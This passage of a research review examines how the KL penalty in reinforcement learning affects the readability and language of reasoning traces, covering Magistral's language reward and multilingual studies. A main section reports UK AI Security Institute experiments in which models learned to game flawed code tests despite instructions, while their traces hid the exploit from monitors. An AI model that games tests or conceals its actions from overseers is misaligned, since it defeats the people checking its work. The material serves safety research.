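Mistral, a French AI company, also trained its first reasoning models without a KL penalty. In *Magistral*, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that early outputs often mixed several languages. They addressed this by adding a small reward for staying in one language, without introducing a KL penalty.

### Why Mistral removed the penalty

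Mistral trained two models. Magistral Medium started from Mistral Medium 3, which could already follow instructions, and learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.8% to 73.6%. Magistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, learned to imitate Magistral Medium's traces before its own reinforcement learning. Mistral used GRPO with several of DAPO's changes, including the looser upper clipping limit and averaging over all tokens in a group.

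Mistral's researchers give two reasons for removing the penalty: the policy moves far from the reference model regardless, and keeping a copy of the reference takes more computation than they think is justified. In a later section on failed approaches, they report that they had tried a KL penalty to control entropy and found that it mainly hindered training. The developers of *Kevin* had a similar experience. Mistral also tried using a moving average of the policy's own weights as the reference, so that the reference would change gradually instead of abruptly, as it did with NVIDIA's resets, but found it simpler to adjust the clipping limit by hand.

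The first reason is hard to reconcile with the failed experiment. If the policy moves just as far with the penalty, the penalty should have little effect, yet it hindered training. Both could be true at different penalty strengths, but the researchers give no coefficient. They also don't describe the text that the penalized runs produced, which would have been useful because Magistral Medium started from an instruction-tuned model, the case in which Lambert thought the penalty might still help.

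### Mixed languages in coherent outputs

In preliminary experiments without language constraints, the Mistral team frequently saw outputs that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The researchers describe these outputs as coherent but undesirable for users. They add that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code often leads models to mix languages if nothing is done to prevent it.

Rastogi and colleagues changed their recipe because of this readability problem, but they give no rate or example of it. They do not say whether the preliminary runs already lacked the KL penalty, and they do not compare them with a run that had one. They also do not say how often the starting model mixed languages on the same problems. Such mixing can also occur with a weak penalty, as it did in R1-Zero.

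The word "coherent" suggests that the reasoning still made sense to someone who could read all the languages involved. A user who knew only English could not have followed the parts in other languages. The team did see incoherent text when it sampled at temperatures above 1.0 while training Magistral Small, so it kept the temperature at 1.0, whereas NVIDIA had trained at 1.2.

### How the language reward works

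Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. For each response, a program removed mathematical notation and code from the problem, the trace and the answer, then ran the fastText language classifier on each of the three. If it classified all three as the same language, the reward increased by 0.1.

The other parts of the reward are 0.1 for following the required format and 0.9 for a correct result. A response in the wrong format earns nothing and goes no further. Leaving length aside, a correctly formatted response can earn one of four totals:

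| Response | Same language throughout | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Suppose two traces both solve a problem posed in French, one in French and the other switching to Chinese for most of the work. Without the language reward, both would earn 1.0. With it, the French trace earns 0.1 more. But if the French trace gets the answer wrong, it earns only 0.2, and training favors the correct mixed-language trace.

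A style that succeeds with probability $p$ receives an average reward of $0.1+0.9p$, plus 0.1 if it keeps to one language. Mixing languages therefore increases the average reward only if it raises the success rate by more than $0.1/0.9$, or about 11 percentage points. A separate penalty for overlong responses, which also reaches 0.1, can change this threshold. If a French trace runs to the length limit, the full penalty cancels its language bonus, so a shorter mixed trace can receive the same reward.

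The bonus also provides a training signal when every answer is right. Mistral discards groups in which all outputs earn the same reward, but with the bonus it would keep a group of eight correct outputs, six in one language and two mixed. Before rescaling, the advantages would be 0.025 for the single-language outputs and −0.075 for the mixed ones, compared with ±0.45 in a group with four right and four wrong answers, all in one language. Original GRPO rescales within each group, which would enlarge the language advantages to 0.58 and −1.73. Mistral rescales across a larger batch instead, so a difference in language still counts for much less than a difference in correctness.

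The language reward only partly protects readability. A classifier that assigns each passage one main language would probably still label a long English trace as English if it contained a few Russian words, and the language mixing the team had seen included scattered foreign words. The reward also doesn't discourage repetition or private shorthand, since a cryptic trace in English earns the same bonus as a clear one.

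### Mistral's results

Rastogi and colleagues report that these changes were enough to make the model follow the user's language closely, with minimal switching and no loss of reasoning performance, but they do not give switching rates from before or after. The system prompt also included an instruction to write thoughts in the language of the task, and the team did not test this instruction, the translated problems and the reward separately. The same prompt allowed the model to be "as casual and as long as you want" in its thoughts, which increased entropy and so helped exploration. This wording may also have encouraged traces that read like rough notes.

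On translated versions of AIME 2024, Magistral Medium reasoned and answered in the language of the question. It scored 73.6% in English, between 65.0% and 69.3% in French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, and 63.7% in Chinese. The researchers suggest that the language constraint may explain the lower scores, though the starting model showed a similar drop. At least on these questions, the language bonus is just large enough to offset even the largest gap, 9.9 points in Chinese. If the model could match its English score on the Chinese questions by reasoning in English, its average reward would be 0.762, against 0.773 for reasoning in Chinese.

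Mistral also found that the model could write traces in languages outside the translated set. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) supports this finding for models trained on several languages. When the researchers rewarded models for reasoning in the prompt's language, models trained in a single language used that language in 94.9% of traces. On prompts in unfamiliar languages, the same models matched the prompt's language only 35% of the time, while models trained on many languages matched it consistently.

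### When a reward of 0.1 is too small

In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested a reward modeled on Mistral's, with 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for language. They trained two of DeepSeek's distilled models on mathematics problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. A response counted as consistent only if a detector found only the prompt's language in both the trace and the answer. The table gives the average consistency across the five languages.

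| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 8.3% |
| Accuracy reward only | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 for accuracy, 0.1 for language | 0% | 76.0% |
| Strict language reward, first round | 99.2% | 99.2% |

The strict reward gives −1 to any response in the wrong language, even if the answer is correct. It came with another reward for reaching the same intermediate results as the model's own English reasoning, but the smaller model was just as consistent without it.

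After training on accuracy alone, the models mostly responded in English, so a score of 0% here does not mean that the traces mixed languages. Someone who asked a question in Thai might find such a trace useless even if it was clear to an English speaker.

The 11-point threshold helps explain why the 0.1 bonus failed on the smaller model. With the accuracy reward alone, that model scored 11.2 to 26.4 points higher, depending on the language, than a version held to the prompt's language without the extra alignment reward. Reasoning in English therefore added more reward than the bonus did in all five languages. The larger model fits the calculation less well. It kept to French and Portuguese, which lowered its accuracy by about 8 and 5 points. But it also kept mostly to Japanese and Thai, which lowered its accuracy by about 19 and 16 points, so training does not always lead to the style with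 the highest reward. In Korean, its language consistency was zero.

In *Think Natively*, Zhang and colleagues train without a KL penalty. The GRPO objective they print includes the KL term, but their training settings list its coefficient as 0.0. Their results therefore show what different rewards do without the penalty.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, also set $\beta$ to zero, which they describe as common practice. Their method, LANG, gives a reward of 1 only if the language, the format and the answer are all correct, and 0 otherwise. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct responded in the language of the question only 23.3% of the time on MMATH, a set of mathematics problems in ten languages.

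Their results for the 7B version show that a change of language can go unnoticed if only accuracy is measured. Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy from 23.8% to 28.9%, but the share of responses that were both correct and in the user's language fell from 6.0% to 3.3%. Adding a language reward raised that share to 26.3%, with overall accuracy at 26.7%.

With an all-or-nothing reward, if a model almost never solves a Thai problem in Thai, every sample gets 0 and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. LANG therefore puts the beginning of a worked solution in the prompt, in the right language, and shortens this hint as training goes on. With hints, accuracy reached 29.4%, and 28.6% of responses were both correct and in the user's language.

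Fan and colleagues also measured repetition, as the share of words that occur more than once in a response. In a pilot run that kept the hints throughout training, responses became longer and much more repetitive when the model had to work without hints. LANG lengthened responses without this increase in repetition. The share of repeated words tends to rise with length even in good prose, so part of the increase in the pilot run may reflect length alone. The comparison concerns the hints and does not test the KL penalty.

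### Whether a penalty could have kept the language

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) followed the switch to English during training. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B Instruct with GRPO on school mathematics problems translated into Ukrainian. The share of Ukrainian words in its responses fell from about 83% to 0.3%, while accuracy rose by 17.1 points to 70.9%. When the researchers added a reward for that share, it was 81.6% after training, and accuracy reached 62.5%.

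The difficulty of the problems also affected which language a model wrote in. A Qwen model trained on easy Korean problems still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps. When the researchers added harder problems, the share fell to 14.5%.

They did not compare runs with and without the KL penalty, but the earlier formula gives a rough estimate of its possible effect. In the Ukrainian experiment, reasoning in English added about 8.4 points of accuracy. If training can change only how often the model uses each language, then with $\beta=0.04$ it multiplies the odds of Ukrainian over English by $e^{-0.084/0.04}$, or about 0.12. A model that began with nine Ukrainian traces for every English one would end up with roughly equal numbers of each. At R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001, practically no Ukrainian would remain.

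The KL penalty would have done more to limit the language mixing Mistral saw if mixing brought little or no gain in accuracy and the starting model rarely mixed languages. Rastogi and colleagues don't report how mixing affected accuracy or how often the starting model did it.

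## The UK AI Security Institute runs: the penalty and whether traces say what the model does

Mistral's reward kept traces in the user's language, but such traces can still leave out what the model goes on to do. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied this problem in *Preliminary investigation* (June 2026). They trained the same models with and without a KL penalty and checked whether each trace matched the answer that followed. The traces were less faithful with the penalty.

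### Models that learned to game the tests

The researchers studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. They chose programming problems so hard that the model solved fewer than 2% of them, and they left known flaws in the system that tested its code. They described these flaws in the prompt and told the model not to use them. Honest attempts almost never earned the main reward, and the models learned to exploit the flaws despite this instruction.

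The team had first noticed the penalty's effect three months earlier, while trying to reproduce a study by Anthropic. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026) describes the setup. A response earned 1 point for putting its reasoning in the required tags and 4 more if its code also passed the tests. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. For the Olmo models, whose developers publish every stage of training, the team started from instruction-tuned versions.

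For the June study, the researchers used DAPO's objective and added a KL penalty like GRPO's, with $\beta=0.02$. That is half the value in *DeepSeekMath*, but 20 times R1-Zero's and 200 times NVIDIA's. They trained Olmo-3-32B with and without the penalty, using three random seeds and keeping everything else the same. A language model judged the traces, counting a trace as unfaithful if it described an honest attempt while the code gamed the tests, or the reverse.

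### Less faithful traces in every seed

In all three seeds, Olmo learned to game the tests with the penalty on, but its traces were less faithful than without the penalty. Typically, Olmo worked through the problem in its trace as if to solve it, then wrote code that exploited a flaw. Because the seeds agree, chance is a less likely explanation here than for the visual-spatial result.

Qwen-2.5-32B showed the same tendency less clearly. Its traces were often unfaithful even without the penalty, and the rate rose to nearly 100% with it. Golechha and colleagues suspect that Qwen's earlier training on correct solutions to similar problems explains the high rate without the penalty. If so, the model had a strong habit of writing conventional solutions before this training began.

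The researchers also tried two remedies. Applying the penalty only to the code, and not to the trace, roughly halved the rate of unfaithful traces. Keeping the penalty but deducting 0.5 from the reward whenever a trace was unfaithful made the traces faithful, although a successful exploit still earned a reward of 4.

### How the penalty could separate the trace from the code

The researchers explain the result by treating the KL penalty as a hidden reward on the trace. In expectation, it has the same effect as adding

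$$-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}$$

to the reward for each token $o_t$, given the question $q$ and the text so far. If the policy makes a token ten times as probable as the reference does, that token costs about 0.046. The reference model has not learned to game the tests, and its prompt forbids it, so it presumably writes mostly about honest solutions. A sentence that plans an exploit therefore costs more than a conventional one.

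The exploit in the code also departs from the reference, but the reward of 4 easily covers that cost. The reward covers the cost of the planning sentence only if the model needs to write the plan in order to carry it out. The researchers set out what they expect in each case:

| Flaw in the tests | Model needs to reason in writing to exploit it | KL penalty | Expected trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | On or off | Describes a real attempt |
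| Yes | Yes | On or off | Describes the exploit |
| Yes | No | On | Describes an honest attempt while the code games the tests |
| Yes | No | Off | Describes the exploit by default, but may drift |

Two findings fit this explanation. The KL divergence on trace tokens was much lower when traces were unfaithful than when the researchers rewarded faithfulness, so the unfaithful traces stayed closer to the reference model's writing. A reader of the March post also tested one of the released checkpoints with its trace removed. The model still gamed the tests in all 20 samples but failed badly at the actual problem, so the trace seems to have helped with the problem itself and not with gaming the tests.

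*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes a similar argument about a different reward, which favors the answer that most of the model's own samples give. Every token that departs from the reference model adds to the KL penalty, so changing a short answer adds less than changing a long line of reasoning. If 1,000 reasoning tokens each add 0.1 to the divergence, the total is 100, while ten answer tokens that each add 2 total only 20. The argument applies less directly to the coding experiment, because a model could admit to an exploit in one sentence without rewriting the trace.

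The penalty made up only about 2 to 3% of the total loss, but a term this small can still have a large effect if it always pushes in the same direction. When the exploit works regardless of how the trace is worded, the test reward pushes the wording in random directions that tend to cancel out. The total of these random pushes grows only with the square root of the number of samples, while the penalty's total grows in proportion to that number. If each random push has a size of 1 and the penalty adds a steady push of 0.025, the penalty's total catches up after about 1,600 samples.

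Golechha and colleagues support this point by citing *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) for the claim that a 1% share of the loss is enough to bias a model, but that percentage does not appear in the paper. Vassoyan and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model, with a KL coefficient of 5, to add numbers one digit longer than those it had learned on. At a few decisive tokens, the probability of the right choice often fell back to its starting level. So a penalty can undo what a model has learned at particular tokens, but the coefficient here was 250 times the one in the Olmo runs.

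### Why the penalty need not always favor silence

The formula for equally rewarded texts shows what the explanation depends on. Write $h$ for a trace that describes an honest attempt, $m$ for one that mentions the exploit, and $e$ for code that uses it. Both combinations earn the same reward, so at the optimum their odds are those of the reference model:

$$\frac{\pi^*(h,e)}{\pi^*(m,e)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(e\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(e\mid m)}.$$

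Suppose the reference model mentions the exploit in 1% of traces and then uses it half the time. If it also uses the exploit after 2% of honest-looking traces, unmentioned exploits are about four times as common as mentioned ones. If that rate is only 0.1%, mentioned exploits are about five times as common. The penalty therefore favors silence only when the reference model is fairly likely to use the exploit after an honest-looking trace. A reader of the June post made a similar comparison and inferred from the measured divergences that following an honest-looking trace with an exploit probably incurred a smaller penalty than planning the exploit openly.

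The same reader noted that this account does not explain why unfaithful traces persisted when the penalty covered only the code. In that case, mentioning the exploit in the trace is not penalized, and it lowers the penalty on the code by making the exploit more probable under the reference. Training should therefore favor mentioning it. But the reduction in the penalty is small, so training may not have responded much to it. In the first example, it is $0.02\times\log(0.5/0.02)$, or about 0.06, compared with a reward of 4.

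### What the judge measured

In these experiments, a trace counts as faithful as long as it agrees with the code, which is easier to check than whether the trace helped produce the code. If a model can exploit a flaw without any reasoning, a trace that describes the exploit counts as faithful even if it had no effect on the code. The description is still useful to an overseer trying to catch the exploit.

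The results also depend on the judge, and the researchers do not report checking its verdicts against human labels. For many of the March runs they had instead used a keyword search, which can count a trace that considers and rejects an exploit as one that plans to use it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models had learned to write two traces in succession and described the exploit in only one, so a judge would need to read both.

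Something other than the penalty may also cause such omissions. In some of the March runs, Golechha and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about the exploits, then also described the exploits in the prompt. In these runs, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model gamed the tests without mentioning it in its traces, according to the keyword search. The researchers had set $\beta$ to zero for training with these documents. If they kept that setting in these runs, the penalty cannot explain the omission.

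In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model to make biased loan decisions, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to base its decisions entirely on the chosen attribute but rarely gave that attribute as a reason. The experiment did not compare training with and without a KL penalty, so it shows only that reinforcement learning can change a model's decisions without changing its explanations to match.

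The setting was also narrow, because the same few exploits worked on every problem and the model could memorize them. More varied flaws might require written reasoning to find, and the researchers expect that the reward would then keep the trace faithful. However, they found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could almost always identify known exploits in several other test environments without reasoning first. This makes unfaithful traces more plausible in those environments, though identifying an exploit when asked is not the same as learning to use it during training.

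It is unclear how many current training runs use a KL penalty, the other condition. Golechha and colleagues say they do not know whether the leading companies use one. They list Kimi among the open models trained with a KL-style penalty or an equivalent term, but Lambert lists it in a lecture among those trained without one. The June comparison also used only one nonzero value of $\beta$, so it does not show whether the much smaller values used for R1-Zero or NVIDIA's models would have the same effect.

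### Readability and the released traces

The researchers did not score readability in the June study. They mention legibility as one reason to include a KL penalty and warn that a model trained without one might drift away from text that people can read, but these are assumptions that none of their reported comparisons tests.

In an appendix to the March post, the researchers compare two runs of Olmo-7B that differ only in the KL penalty, with $\beta$ set to 0 in one and 0.02 in the other. They used one monitor to check the traces for faithfulness and another to check for gibberish. The run with the penalty had substantially more unfaithful traces, even though both runs gamed the tests at a similar rate and the prompt in both stressed that the reasoning must match the output. The researchers plot the gibberish rates for both runs but do not discuss them. These rates directly measure one kind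 of readability failure with and without the penalty, but a single pair of runs is weak evidence.

The post also says that reinforcement learning can sometimes leave garbled text in a model's reasoning. An earlier judge had mistaken such text for strategic thinking in tests for misaligned behavior. The post gives no rate for the garbled text and does not connect it with the KL penalty.

The released material should allow a proper comparison. The team says it has published the June study's checkpoints and training samples, including the traces, and the March post links to transcripts from both Olmo-7B runs. Someone could take traces from the same problems and training steps, hide which run each came from, and grade them for language mixing, repetition, gibberish and shifted word meanings. Traces from the starting model would show which of these faults were there before training.

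The traces would also need to be similar in content. A short plan to exploit a flaw is probably easier to follow than a long, failed attempt at a hard problem. If more traces from the run without the penalty contain such plans, they could seem more readable just because they discuss something simpler. Comparing only traces that attempt an honest solution would reduce this problem, though the two runs might attempt honest solutions on different problems.

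The legibility scale from Emmons and colleagues would be a reasonable starting point. None of the traces they graded scored below the middle of the scale, so detecting a small difference between runs might take many traces. They got similar results when they repeated the grading with Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but two models from the same family may make the same mistakes, so human readers should check a sample. Their coverage score could not replace the faithfulness judge, because they do not intend it to directly penalize a trace for contradicting the answer.

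### Natural text that leaves out the exploit

An unfaithful trace could discuss an algorithm clearly, much as the original model would have, and give a reviewer no warning that the code would game the tests. A clumsier trace that mentioned the exploit would be more useful. The KL penalty discourages text that is improbable under the reference model, which can include both odd wording and mentions of newly learned behavior. Keeping the penalty for readability may therefore make traces less informative, especially about behavior the model can carry out without working through it in writing.

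Both remedies for the trade-off have drawbacks. Applying the penalty only to the code gives up its main benefit for readability, which is protecting the trace's style, and many traces were still unfaithful. The deduction for unfaithful traces worked better and left the penalty in place. Like Mistral's language reward, it targets one specific failure. But the researchers used the same judge to train and monitor the model, and they acknowledge that the model could learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more honest.

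The models with faithful traces also scored higher on separate tests of misaligned behavior, whether the researchers had removed the penalty or rewarded faithfulness. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons openly about gaming the tests may absorb the behavior more deeply and carry it into other situations. In their March post, they also raise the possibility that misalignment is harder to detect in models that do not write about their goals.

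## What the cases share and where they differ

Researchers compared training with and without the KL penalty in seven of the ten cases below. Only one of those comparisons, a pair of Olmo-7B runs, included a measure of readability.

| Case | Starting checkpoint | β | KL term varied? | Outcomes measured | Trace text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Base model | 0.001, with resets | No | Accuracy | Remark: poor readability, mixed languages |
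| DAPO | Base model | 0 | No | Accuracy, length, entropy | Remark: gibberish and repetition in very long samples |
| Dr. GRPO | Base models | 0 | No | Accuracy, length, self-reflection | Nothing on readability |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Base models | 0 (value in penalized runs not given) | Yes | Reward, accuracy, length | Measured repetition, but for PPO against GRPO |
| Skywork-OR1 | Distilled from R1 | 0; 0.001 in the ablation | Yes | Accuracy, KL divergence | Nothing on readability |
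| Visual-spatial reasoning | Qwen2-VL | 0.0001 or 0 | Yes | Accuracy, format reward | Remark: empty reasoning sections |
| NVIDIA | Distilled from R1 | 0.0001, with resets; 0 in one test | Yes | Accuracy, length, entropy | Remark: repeated answers |
| Magistral | Instruction-tuned model | 0 | Yes, without figures | Accuracy, length, entropy | Remark: mixed languages |
| UK AI Security Institute, June 2026 | Olmo-3-32B, Qwen-2.5-32B | 0 or 0.02 | Yes | Gaming of tests, KL divergence | Measured faithfulness, not readability |
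| UK AI Security Institute, March 2026 | Olmo-7B | 0 or 0.02 | Yes | Gaming of tests | Measured faithfulness; plotted gibberish without discussing it |

### How well the starting model can follow the trace

Another experiment came close to measuring readability at several penalty strengths. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics with a 0-or-1 reward. They then measured how well a frozen copy of the starting model could predict the trained model's traces, using the average surprise per token, which is low when the frozen copy assigns high probability to each next token. They also had the two models alternate reasoning steps and recorded how much of the trained model's accuracy remained.

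| Training | Solved in four attempts | Accuracy kept when taking turns | Surprise per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, step 200 | 55.6% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| GRPO, step 120 | 53.1% | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| GRPO with β = 0.001 | 55.2% | 94.3% | 0.131 |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 50.2% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

The settings listed for the first two rows include no KL coefficient, so those runs presumably had no KL penalty. In tandem training, a coin flip decides whether the trained model or the frozen model writes each new word, so the frozen model writes about half of each practice trace. The trained model is therefore rewarded only when its reasoning works alongside text in the original style.

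Runs with the penalty should score better on this measure, as they should on perplexity, but a coefficient of 0.001 made no difference. A coefficient of 0.1 made the traces more predictable but lowered accuracy by about five points. Stopping ordinary GRPO at step 120 made them equally predictable and seemed to lower accuracy less, but that comparison is weak because each accuracy figure is uncertain by about two points.

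The model trained with ordinary GRPO, apparently without a KL penalty, had moved from its original style toward that of a formatted report, not toward gibberish. The tokens it overused most were headings, bold labels and horizontal rules. Jiao and colleagues also showed single steps to a judge model, without the problem or the earlier reasoning, and asked whether each step made sense by itself. By this test, 37.6% of the starting model's steps depended on earlier text, compared with 35.5% after GRPO, a slight improvement in one aspect of readability. But the model already followed instructions before training, and its responses were limited to 3,000 tokens, so the result may not hold for the much longer traces in which the DAPO team saw gibberish.

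### Other reasons one recipe's traces may be clearer

The recipes differ in so many ways that comparing traces across them reveals little about the penalty. For example, they start from different models. If traces from Skywork's or NVIDIA's models are clear, the reason may be their earlier training on R1's outputs, which base models lack.

The clipping limit also matters. *Sparse but Critical* compares two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with DAPO, with upper limits of 0.2 and 0.28. The higher limit changed next-token probabilities at more positions, including more where the base model had been confident, but its largest changes were smaller. A model is usually confident that an English sentence will continue in English, so a higher limit might make it easier for training to override that expectation, though the study did not test this.

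Recipes also differ in sampling temperature, loss averaging and length penalties, all of which can affect wording. For instance, Jiao's team sampled at a temperature of 0.6, while NVIDIA used 1.2.

A language reward can hide the effect of removing the KL penalty. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes GRPO training with $\beta=0$ and a reward that depends partly on whether the trace is in the right language. If a model trained this way keeps to one language, the reward may be the reason.

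Training length may matter as much as the penalty. In the experiment by Jiao's team, 80 more steps of ordinary GRPO raised surprise from 0.114 to 0.129, an increase equal to the gap between the strongly penalized run and the final unpenalized one. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 200-step ablation is therefore weak evidence about what happens in a run as long as R1-Zero's.

### Different versions of the penalty

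Two runs with the same $\beta$ can have very different penalties. GRPO adds the KL term to the loss, while many older recipes subtract it from the reward. Shah and colleagues show that the placement changes what the model learns, and that the result also depends on the formula used to estimate the divergence. For a sampled token, let $r=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. The two common estimates are

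$$K_1=-\log r,\qquad K_3=r-1-\log r.$$

GRPO uses $K_3$ in the loss. Of the four combinations of estimate and placement, only $K_1$ in the reward has the right gradient.

Suppose the reference model chooses a clear word 99% of the time and an odd one 1% of the time. The table applies the gradient formulas to a policy that now chooses the odd word either 50% or 99% of the time. Each number is the average push on the log-odds of the odd word, before multiplication by $\beta$. A positive number means the penalty pushes the policy back toward the clear word.

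| Version of the penalty | Push when the odd word is at 50% | Push when the odd word is at 99% | Training in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | 1.15 | 0.09 | Stable |
| $K_1$ in the loss | 0 | 0 | Unstable at some strengths |
| $K_3$ in the reward | 0.66 | −0.89 | Collapsed |
| $K_3$ in the loss, as in GRPO | 0.49 | 0.98 | Stable |

With $K_1$ in the loss, the pushes cancel out on average and leave only noise. An ablation that used this version would in effect compare two runs without a penalty, one noisier than the other. With $K_3$ in the reward, the push reverses once the odd word dominates. The clear word is then much rarer than under the reference, so its estimate is very large, and subtracting that estimate from the reward makes the word rarer still.

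The last column comes from training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. For Qwen with $\beta=0.05$, putting $K_1$ in the reward gave higher accuracy than GRPO's version. The average relative gain was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training task. Raising $\beta$ lowered accuracy with either version. Shah's team did not examine the wording of the responses, so it is unclear whether the more accurate version also keeps traces more readable.

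Placement also determines which tokens the penalty can affect. A penalty in the reward can discourage an early word that tends to lead to unusual text later, while a penalty in the loss acts only on the token that departs from the reference model. This may partly explain why unfaithful traces persisted in the UK AI Security Institute's experiment when the penalty covered only the code. Mentioning the exploit in the trace would have lowered the penalty on the code, but if the penalty was in the loss, as in GRPO, that reduction would not have reinforced the trace tokens that mentioned it. This alone would not explain the unfaithful traces that remained.

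GRPO's version of the KL penalty has another flaw when a recipe makes several updates from one batch of samples. The samples come from the policy before those updates, so a token that has since become twice as likely should count twice as much in the estimate of the current divergence. GRPO doesn't make this adjustment. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive the missing weight in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* and show that without it the gradient does not match the intended objective. The penalty's strength in practice therefore depends partly on how often a recipe reuses its samples.

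The reference model differs between recipes too. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, describes a KL penalty that measures distance from the policy just before the update. The algorithm halves or doubles $\beta$ to keep each update near a target size. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses $\beta=0.04$, the same value as *DeepSeekMath*, but measures distance from the policy that produced the current samples. In its tests on models trained from scratch, GRPO collapsed without this penalty when rewards were sparse. Both penalties limit abrupt changes, but neither directly penalizes gradual drift from the original model's way of writing.

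### What may keep traces readable without a penalty

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that an objective with $\beta=0$ does not refer to the base model. Any tendency to keep the original style must therefore come from the training procedure, perhaps mainly because the model learns from its own samples.

*RL's Razor* tests how far this kind of training moves a model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, either with GRPO and no KL penalty or by fine-tuning it on supplied answers. They repeated the training with dozens of settings to compare models with similar accuracy on the new task. The GRPO models stayed closer to the starting model, and their scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. Fine-tuning on supplied answers often lowered those scores substantially.

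To find the cause, they compared four training methods on the science questions. Two learned from the model's own samples and two from outside text, and in each pair only one method also learned from wrong answers. For the same accuracy, the methods that used the model's own samples changed the model less, whether or not they learned from wrong answers. *Sparse but Critical* found a similar contrast in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, where supervised fine-tuning changed the next-token probabilities at many more positions than DAPO did. Where DAPO made large changes, it mostly shifted probability among words that were already plausible under the base model.

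These results are evidence against a model suddenly adopting an invented vocabulary. They are weaker evidence against language mixing or terse notes, which a base model may already produce with reasonable probability. The experiments measured benchmark scores and changes in probability, not whether a person could follow the text. *RL's Razor* leaves open whether its findings hold for the largest models.

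Clipping is a limited safeguard because large changes can still build up over many updates. With an upper limit of 0.2, a word that starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 could reach 50% in 35 updates if each one raised it by the full 20%. The same rise would take 26 updates with DAPO's limit of 0.28 and 19 with NVIDIA's 0.4. If a recipe makes just one update from each batch, clipping has no effect because the new and old policies are identical when the update is calculated.

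### Chance and brevity in the choice of wording

The grammar experiment in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (October 2026) also shows how chance can change a model's wording. Its checker accepted both phrases in pairs such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote".

Without a KL penalty or a length penalty, the share of shorter versions ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed. The reward favored neither wording, yet training could push the model to use only one. A KL penalty should resist this kind of drift among equally rewarded texts. The result also shows that a model learning from its own samples may not keep its original mixture of styles. If one version happens to appear more often among the successful samples, training makes it more common in the next batch, so the imbalance can grow.

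Length pressure explains the direction of the change. With $\beta=0$, even the weakest length penalty made every seed settle on the shorter wording. With $\beta=0.04$, the preference grew more gradually as the length penalty increased. If two versions are equally correct and the shorter one saves $\Delta$ tokens, a penalty of $\lambda$ per token changes the odds in its favor at the optimum by a factor of

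$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda\Delta}{\beta}\right).$$

For one saved token, the experiment's three nonzero length penalties (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1) give factors of about 1.3, 2.1 and 12. With $\beta=0$, the model can keep moving toward the shorter version without such a limit for as long as training continues. The length penalty thus pushed all the seeds in the same direction, and the lack of a KL penalty let them reach the point of producing the shorter version almost every time.

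The evidence comes from only 24 small runs on single sentences. The paper also surveys writing by recent commercial and open models, and finds that they overuse several features that slow readers down, such as rare word pairs. In the Olmo 3 family, this overuse grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model to the reasoning model. But the survey covers essays and replies to users, not reasoning traces, and the models differ in much more than their KL penalties. The survey therefore cannot show that removing the penalty made any of them harder to read.

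### The dispute over drift by default

In 2026, AI safety researchers argued on an online forum about whether traces become hard to read by default when training rewards only the outcome. Some expect word meanings to drift because nothing in the reward keeps them fixed. They compare the likely result to private notes that only the writer understands, and do not necessarily expect an entirely new language.

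Their main example is o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Its traces use words such as "overshadow" and "illusions" far more often than ordinary web text does, often where the usual meaning makes no sense. Traces from before the model's safety training contain less pointless repetition, but already use some words in new senses. The researchers also cite R1-Zero's poor readability. When another model's traces are clear, they suspect that its developers applied some pressure to them, for example by fine-tuning the model on readable examples.

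The skeptics attribute the odd wording to the text a model learns from before reinforcement learning and to faults in the training itself. They note that o3's traces are unusually strange, while most other reasoning models, including some more capable ones, write in much more ordinary English. If odd wording does not help a model solve problems, better training should be able to remove it. They also argue that a later model can pick up odd wording by training on an earlier model's traces.

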